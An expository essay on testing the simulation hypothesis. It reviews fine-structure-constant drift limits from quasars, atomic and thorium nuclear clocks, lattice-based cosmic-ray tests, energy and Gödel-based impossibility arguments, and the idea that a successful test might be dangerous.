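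That limit may be slightly too tight. The average combines 18 observing dates, and the separate values scatter about twice as widely as expected from their error bars. Doubling the final error would loosen the limit to roughly 0.75 ppm, still only a tenth of the 2001 signal. The more serious limitation is that the galaxy has a redshift of 0.89, and the 2001 paper also found no variation at redshifts below about 1. The ALMA result therefore places little constraint on a change that had finished earlier.

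The result is stronger evidence against the supposed dipole. PKS 1830−211 lies about 39 degrees from one of its poles, and a second quasar the team observed lies about 38 degrees from the other. The 2011 dipole implies a difference of about 13 ppm between the two quasars, and the team found a difference of less than 1.6 ppm. Two sources at different redshifts are a small sample, but the predicted difference was large.

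*Constraints on the variation of the fine-structure constant* (2024) looks further back in time, using James Webb Space Telescope observations of galaxies. It uses pairs of oxygen emission lines in 621 spectra and finds no change over 13.2 billion years, with a combined result of (0.2 ± 0.7) × 10⁻⁴. The error is ten times the size of the 2001 signal, so the test covers the right period but is too imprecise to confirm or rule out that signal.

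*The fine structure constant* (2025), a review of the measurements, still treats variations in space and time as possible. *The Cosmological Parameters (2025)* (2026), a standard reference review, calls the quasar evidence "presently controversial". But newer instruments have found no variation and the older ones had known faults, so calibration error now looks like a much more likely explanation for that evidence than a changing constant.

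### What clocks can and cannot exclude

An optical atomic clock locks a laser to the frequency at which an atom absorbs light. Physicists look for drift by comparing two such frequencies that depend differently on α. Both frequencies in the most useful pair so far belong to the ytterbium-171 ion. If α changed by one part in a billion, their ratio would change by about seven parts in a billion.

Germany's national metrology institute, PTB, has measured this ratio repeatedly and derived a drift in α of (1.8 ± 2.5) × 10⁻¹⁹ a year. *Optical Ion Clock with Engineered Immunity to Motion-Induced Frequency Shifts* (Lide, Hardin and Sanner, 2026) added about eight days of data from a new clock in Colorado. The combined record covers ten years and gives a drift of (2.4 ± 2.7) × 10⁻¹⁹ a year. Both results are consistent with zero. The new limit is slightly looser than the German one, but it no longer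 depends on one laboratory's equipment.

The 2001 signal can be put on the same scale by spreading it evenly over ten billion years:

$$\frac{0.72\times10^{-5}}{10^{10}\ \text{years}} \approx 7\times10^{-16}\ \text{per year}$$

The new clock result limits any drift to about 8 × 10⁻¹⁹ a year, taking two standard errors above the central value. A steady drift at the rate reported in 2001 would be about 900 times faster. Clocks could not have detected such a drift when the quasar paper came out, because the laboratory limit it quoted was 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year, about fifty times too weak.

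But a clock measures only how fast α is changing now. If α rose by 7 ppm between twelve and eight billion years ago and then stopped changing, every clock on Earth would show zero drift and the quasar result would still be correct. Barrow and Webb made this point in Scientific American, calling the three years then covered by the best clocks "a cosmic eyeblink", and ten years is hardly better. *Varying fundamental constants cosmography* (2025) combines 27 dedicated quasar measurements with the clock limit, but its estimate of the present rate of change comes from the clocks alone. Only old light, or something like Oklo, can test the earlier history.

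### Thorium clocks

A clock that uses an atomic nucleus could be far more sensitive. The nucleus of thorium-229 has an excited state only 8.4 electronvolts above its lowest state, close enough for a laser to reach. According to *Colloquium* (2026), a review of nuclear clocks, the gap is this small because much larger electrical and nuclear energies almost cancel. A slight change in α would therefore change the gap by a much larger fraction.

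*Fine-structure constant sensitivity of the Th-229 nuclear clock transition* (2024) puts the amplification at 5,900 ± 2,300. In an announcement by TU Wien, the Vienna university that made the thorium crystals, the physicist Thorsten Schumm described this as an improvement "by a factor of six thousand". The figure is a measure of how strongly the transition responds to α, and nobody has yet measured α's drift that precisely. It is also less certain than it sounds because it assumes that the nucleus has a simple elongated shape. *On the Structure of the Nuclear-Clock Isotope 229Th Beyond Quadratic Order* (2026) finds that finer details of the shape, which existing measurements have not determined, could change the sensitivity substantially.

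In June 2026 Toscani De Col, Riebner and colleagues (2026), in *A thorium-229 optical nuclear clock with feedback loop*, reported the first clock in which feedback from thorium nuclei controls the laser's frequency. They compared it with an ytterbium clock for 23 hours. If the amplification is 10,000, their data give a drift in α of (2 ± 4) × 10⁻¹⁸ a day. Scaled to a year, the error is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is more than 5,000 times the error on the ytterbium limit but, after only a day of data, already only about twice the 7 × 10⁻¹⁶ a year calculated above.

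Longer runs will not automatically improve the figure, because the laser has to be realigned before each run and then passes through a slightly different part of the crystal, where strain probably shifts the frequency. Runs on different days therefore agree only to about 5 parts in 10¹³. With an amplification of 10,000, two runs a year apart could measure the drift to roughly 5 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is about 200 times worse than ytterbium. Better crystals should help, and *The 229Th Isomer* (2026) notes that a thorium clock could rival the limits set by atomic clocks before it becomes as stable as they are.

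### Would a confirmed drift point to simulators?

Physicists already had ordinary explanations for a changing α when Barrow wrote "Glitch". In some theories, space has extra dimensions too small to see, and the true constants belong to the full set of dimensions. The values we measure would change if the extra dimensions slowly grew or shrank. In other theories, a new field fills space and affects the strength of electromagnetism. *HRMOS* (2026), the science case for a planned VLT spectrograph, gives both possibilities as reasons to keep measuring α.

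In 2002 Barrow, Håvard Sandvik and João Magueijo published a model in which a field makes the electron's charge, and so α, vary. α grows slowly while matter dominates the universe and levels off once the expansion begins to accelerate. That is roughly the history needed to reconcile the 2001 quasar result with Oklo. Barrow therefore knew that a drifting constant could have a physical cause, but his essay gives no way to distinguish such a cause from a glitch in a simulation.

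A field that changes α would normally have other effects too, which might help distinguish it from a patch by the simulators. It could make α depend on gravity, in which case clock ratios would vary over the year as the Earth's distance from the Sun changes. Lide and colleagues looked for this variation and found nothing significant. In many unified theories, μ would change along with α. Simulators who simply set α to a new value would cause none of these effects. But a field that interacts very weakly with matter might cause none that we could detect, so their absence would be poor evidence for a patch.

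The timing of a change in α might tell us more. If clocks all over the world jumped together, each by the amount that its own sensitivity to α predicts, that would rule out a fault in any one laboratory. But physics also allows sudden changes. Some theories contain boundaries between regions of space with different values of α. A boundary moving at 300 kilometres per second would take about 40 seconds to cross the Earth, so the clocks would jump one after another. A patch to the simulation could change them all at once, but so could a field that changed everywhere at the same time, although the field would need some reason to jump.

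The pattern closest to the one in Barrow's essay would be a slow drift followed by a sudden return to the old value, as if an error-correcting code had restored a stored number. If α drifted for years, returned to its old value within a single reading, and later did the same again, a field would not explain it well. Even then, physicists could reasonably suspect an unknown law with a preferred value before they suspected simulators. The ytterbium record shows no sign of such a drift.

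## Other proposed tests for a simulated universe, 2012 to 2026

Barrow predicted glitches and drift, which are errors that appear while a simulation is running. Most tests proposed since 2012 look instead for permanent traces of how the simulators compute our world, which could exist even if their program never made a mistake. Some physicists have also argued that nobody could simulate our universe, which would make any search unnecessary.

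### A universe on a grid

The best-known test uses a method from nuclear physics. Physicists calculate the strong nuclear force by replacing continuous space and time with a lattice, a grid of separate points, because a computer cannot store a value for every point in a continuum. The regions they simulate are only a few times wider than a proton. In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012) asked what the inhabitants of a whole universe simulated this way would notice. They cite Barrow's chapter in Carr's book as earlier work on the observable effects of flaws in a simulation. But a lattice would be there from the first moment, and its effects would not build up over time.

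The three physicists assumed a cubic lattice in its simplest form, the "unimproved Wilson action", whose errors are proportional to *b*, the distance between neighbouring points. Physicists today often add terms that cancel the largest errors, but Beane and colleagues supposed that an early simulation of a universe would leave them out to save computation. Simulators would also have a reason to keep the lattice coarse, since in present calculations halving *b* multiplies the computation required by about 64.

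A cubic lattice gives space preferred directions. Along an edge of a cube the next point is one spacing away, while along the cube's long diagonal it is 1.73 spacings away. For a massless particle such as a photon, the energy *E* depends on the three components of momentum *k* like this (in units where the speed of light and ħ are both 1):

$$\sinh^2\!\left(\frac{bE}{2}\right) = \sin^2\!\left(\frac{bk_x}{2}\right) + \sin^2\!\left(\frac{bk_y}{2}\right) + \sin^2\!\left(\frac{bk_z}{2}\right)$$

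At low momentum this reduces to the ordinary rule that energy equals momentum in every direction. The first correction lowers the energy by a fraction (*bk*)²/12 along an edge and (*bk*)²/18 along the diagonal. For a particle at a thousandth of the lattice energy scale 1/*b*, the energies in the two directions differ by only 3 parts in 100 million. The difference is large near the maximum energy the lattice allows, which is 1.76/*b* along an edge and 2.63/*b* along the diagonal. Searching for the difference therefore requires the most energetic particles available, which are cosmic rays.

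Cosmic rays reach about 10²⁰ electronvolts, or 10¹¹ GeV, and then become very rare. Physicists expect a limit in this region, called the GZK cutoff, because faster protons lose energy when they hit photons left over from the Big Bang. A lattice would impose its own limit at roughly 1/*b*. Since particles with 10¹¹ GeV do arrive, 1/*b* must be at least about that large, so

$$b \lesssim \frac{\hbar c}{10^{11}\ \text{GeV}} \approx 2\times10^{-27}\ \text{metres}$$

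This is about 100 million times the Planck length, so a much finer grid could still exist. The bound is also approximate. Beane and colleagues put the GZK cutoff at 6 × 10²⁰ electronvolts, while *The Search for Technosignatures* gives 5 × 10¹⁹, which would double the permitted spacing. *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (Vazza, 2025) cites a single cosmic ray from 1991 with about 3 × 10²⁰ electronvolts, which would cut the spacing to a third.

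If the grid causes the cutoff, the highest-energy cosmic rays should arrive in a pattern with the symmetry of a cube. If the grid is much finer, collisions with cosmic microwave background photons remove the particles before the grid can affect them, so no such pattern appears. Nobody has reported a cubic pattern. The Pierre Auger Observatory in Argentina found in 2017 that cosmic rays above 8 × 10¹⁸ electronvolts arrive more often from one side of the sky. A cubic grid would not explain this imbalance, because opposite directions on a cube are equivalent. Particles near 10²⁰ electronvolts are so rare that a faint cubic pattern among them could have gone unnoticed.

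The simplest lattice would also affect the fine-structure constant, α. Physicists can work out α from the magnetism of the electron or from the recoil of atoms that absorb light, and the lattice would shift the first value much more than the second. In 2012 the two values agreed within their errors, to about one part in a billion, which requires 1/*b* to be at least 4 × 10⁸ GeV. Unlike Barrow's drift, which astronomers would detect by comparing α at different times, this gap between the two methods would stay constant.

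Beane and colleagues come closest to Barrow in a footnote about the cosmological constant, the small energy of empty space that makes the universe's expansion accelerate. They suggest the simulators may have entered zero into a program with too little precision, so the value we observe is a rounding error. They say nobody can test this at present. An ordinary computer stores zero exactly, so the error would more plausibly come from subtracting two large and nearly equal numbers. Even then, a program that rounded the number once and kept it would produce a constant with a strange value that never changed.

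### Would simulators use a grid?

Bostrom sees little reason to expect superintelligent simulators to use a technique as crude as a uniform grid. Covering the observable universe with one would be "wildly computationally profligate", he writes. Even at the largest spacing consistent with cosmic-ray observations, the grid would need about 5 × 10¹⁶⁰ points. He expects simulators to let AI fill in the details instead, and says they could also fake instrument readings and data files.

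Bostrom adds that today's improved lattice methods already remove such artefacts. Beane and colleagues concede much of this, and think that only the very earliest universe simulations would lack the improvements. But the improvements mainly weaken the test that uses α. Any grid with a finite spacing still has a highest possible momentum, so the cosmic-ray test would survive them, at least in principle. Bostrom's stronger objection is that there may be no grid. The missing pattern is therefore evidence against coarse lattices, but not against the kind of simulation he has in mind.

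### Testing rendering on demand

A simulation without a grid might still be detectable from when it computes things. In 2017 the physicist Tom Campbell and three colleagues, including Owhadi, proposed experiments to test whether the universe is rendered on demand. They reasoned that a simulator with limited resources would render a detail only when the information became available to a conscious observer. A measuring device's reading alone would not trigger this, because the device would be part of the simulation.

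Campbell's group proposed variations on the double-slit experiment. Particles that pass one at a time through two slits build up a pattern of stripes on a screen, as waves would. If a detector records which slit each particle went through, the stripes disappear. In standard quantum mechanics, the interaction with the detector is enough to remove them, whether or not anybody reads the record. The group proposed recording the paths and destroying the record before anyone could see it. If the stripes then appeared, quantum mechanics would be wrong and the group's idea would gain support.

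Ordinary experiments already make that outcome unlikely. Gas molecules that bounce off a particle carry away traces of its path and blur the stripes, even when nobody measures the gas. A positive result would also be hard to interpret, because the physicist Eugene Wigner suggested long ago, without invoking simulators, that consciousness might affect quantum measurements. A negative result would rule out only simulators who wait for a conscious observer, because a simulation programmed with quantum mechanics would give the same result as an unsimulated world. *The Search for Technosignatures* cites the group's paper as a source of ideas for anomaly searches but reports no results from the experiments.

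The review also describes a broader version of the idea, in which a particle has no definite state before measurement because the simulators are saving computation. That saving is doubtful, because an ordinary computer has to track all the possibilities and how they interfere. For many particles, this usually takes far more work than giving each a definite position. The computer scientist Aaronson, in *Does fermion doubling make the universe not a computer?*, complains that such proposals treat profound features of quantum mechanics "as if they were defects in programming".

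After two physicists argued in 2017 that ordinary computers cannot efficiently simulate certain quantum systems, some news reports called this proof that we do not live in a simulation. Bostrom replies that the simulators could use quantum computers or fake the results.

### Arguments that a simulation is impossible

Aaronson was responding to a lecture by the physicist David Tong about a problem with lattices. The weak nuclear force treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently, but a simple lattice gives every left-handed particle a matching right-handed one, which removes the difference. Making the lattice finer does not help. Tong presented this as an argument against the simulation hypothesis, then admitted that the claim was "clickbait". Physicists have methods that may solve the problem, including one that adds a dimension of space, but when Aaronson wrote in early 2024,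 nobody had proved that any of them always works. He concludes that physics does not become uncomputable just because the first method fails.

Vazza, an astrophysicist at the University of Bologna, argues from energy. He starts with an upper limit, inspired by the physics of black holes, on the information that a region of radius *R* containing energy *E* can hold:

$$I_{max} = \frac{2\pi E R}{\hbar c \ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

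A computer that erases a bit at temperature *T* must release at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Vazza sets *T* at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of space today, and multiplies the two quantities.

| What the computer simulates | Finest detail | Information | Minimum energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible universe | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ m | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ bits | 9 × 10¹⁰¹ joules |
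| Earth, in full detail | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ m | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ bits | 3 × 10⁵² joules |
| Earth, in less detail | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ m | 1.7 × 10⁵¹ bits | 4 × 10²⁸ joules |

The first figure is about 3 × 10³⁰ times all the energy in the visible universe. The second is comparable to turning a whole cluster of several hundred thousand stars into energy, and the simulators would need roughly that much again at every step. Vazza based the level of detail in the third case on high-energy neutrinos that pass through the Earth and reach our detectors. In the journal version of his paper, setting up this simulation takes the energy the Sun puts out in about two minutes, which an advanced civilisation might manage. Vazza rejects this case because even a black hole used as a computer would need geological ages to simulate one second.

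The inhabitants would not notice the delay, but it would matter to the simulators. It would also weaken Bostrom's argument, which depends on there being many simulations. But Vazza's third case still assumes a simulation that calculates the entire interior of the Earth in equal detail, all the time. Bostrom says critics who assume such a complete simulation "miss the point".

Eliott Edge and Chad Ashton Brown (2026) made a similar objection in *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, a commentary on Vazza's paper in the same journal, *Frontiers in Physics*. They argue that a simulation only needs to give its inhabitants consistent experiences. According to them, Vazza considers this possibility in a single paragraph, where he says that the resources required would "quickly escalate" once several people compared physical experiments. They object that he gives no argument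 for this.

Their own argument that a simulation would need little computation is also incomplete. They cite an estimate that people take in only about ten bits a second, but as Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard objected to Bostrom, a small input can take a lot of computation to produce. Vazza's figures make it very hard to believe that a universe like ours is running a complete copy of itself. He accepts that simulators in a universe with very different physics might succeed.

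Vazza's energy limit also affects Barrow's argument about error correction. Computers can in principle avoid using energy to erase bits by making each step reversible. Error correction is an exception, because it turns several different wrong states into one right state and so loses the record of which error occurred. Erasing each bit of that record takes at least 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules at Vazza's temperature. This is a tiny amount, but simulators who were short of energy would have a reason to check for errors less often, and inhabitants might notice the late corrections.

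In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025), Faizal, Krauss and colleagues claim that no computer, however powerful, could simulate the universe. They treat a final theory of physics as a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving results. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any such system that is consistent and can express arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. They argue that nature contains truths of this kind, such as facts about the microscopic states of black holes, so a complete theory would need a "non-algorithmic" part that no computer could run. Since a simulation is an algorithm, they call the simulation hypothesis "logically impossible rather than merely implausible".

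Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that a computer can follow rules without being able to prove everything about them. His example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. No general method can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will settle down, but a computer can always work out the next step by counting neighbours. Gödel's theorem would prevent a simulation only if working out nature's next step required answering an undecidable question, and nobody has found a physical process for which it does.

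In a 2026 letter to the journal that had printed their paper, Faizal and colleagues restated their position in reply to a different critic. They say that nature realises non-algorithmic truths whether or not humans can grasp them, and they point to undecidable problems in physics, such as whether a quantum material has a gap between its lowest energy and the next. But undecidability here means only that no single method works for every possible material. It does not show that any actual material does something a computer could not imitate, so Redden's objection still stands. Aaronson had also noted in 2024 that even if our laws were uncomputable, the simulators might live in a universe whose computers can do things ours cannot.

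### Looking for anomalies without assuming simulators

*The Search for Technosignatures* lists Barrow's predictions, such as an unexplained drift in α or a brief local violation of a conservation law, as candidate signs of simulation. It warns against attributing every puzzle to intelligence ("alien-of-the-gaps") and against never doing so because one can always imagine another natural explanation ("nature-of-the-gaps"). Astronomers suspected that pulsars might be artificial before they understood them, and the anomaly proved valuable even though its cause was natural. The review also suggests that researchers hide false anomalies in their data to check whether their software finds them, a test that would suit a search for glitches well. Without it, a search that finds no anomalies may only show that the software discards unexpected data.

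In *Does the Universe Have Bugs?*, Han (2026) proposes trying to provoke anomalies in the laboratory. He defines a "cosmic bug" as a physical arrangement that lets an experimenter repeatedly achieve something physicists had thought unattainable. It could be an overlooked consequence of known laws or a sign of new ones, and, most speculatively, it might let people alter the laws locally. Han does not assume that the universe is a simulation or has a designer. He borrows his method from software testers, who feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks.

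An experiment with 30 steps and four possible settings at each step has about 10¹⁸ possible input sequences, and trying them all at one per millisecond would take more than 36 million years. Han suggests that AI could use earlier results to choose what to try next. A search that found nothing could still set "no-bug bounds", provided the researchers stated exactly what they had covered.

He also shows how easily a false bug can arise. Suppose Alice and Bob share a pair of entangled particles, and Alice tries to send Bob a 0 or a 1 faster than light. She measures her particle and keeps only the runs in which the result matches her message. Bob's result matches it in all of those runs too, so the message seems to have arrived. But Alice has discarded half the runs, and when she includes them, Bob's results are random and carry no message.

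Han's requirement that others can repeat the effect protects against such mistakes, but it also excludes most of what Barrow had in mind. A glitch happens without anyone arranging it and may never happen again, especially if the simulators patch the fault. Laboratories around the world could find a bug that worked for a year and then stopped working everywhere. It would then no longer qualify as a bug under Han's rules, even though its disappearance would make it look like the evidence Barrow described.

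### The danger of a successful test

In 2020 Greene warned that finding out whether we live in a simulation might be dangerous. If the simulators want to learn how unsimulated civilisations develop, a simulation becomes less useful once its inhabitants have physical evidence of what they are, because its history then departs from any real one, and the simulators might shut it down. Bostrom agrees that if an experiment could give a clear answer, we should probably not do it, though he takes some comfort in the simulators' ability to fake the result. He says philosophical arguments such as his own carry no such risk, because unsimulated civilisations would think of them too.

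The warning depends on a guess about the simulators' motives. It is also hard to follow, because physicists compare atomic clocks and measure cosmic rays for ordinary scientific reasons. They would presumably do the same in an unsimulated world, so the two worlds' histories would differ only if a test found evidence of a simulation. That no test has ended our world yet is weak evidence that testing is safe, since nobody would survive the end of a simulation to report it.
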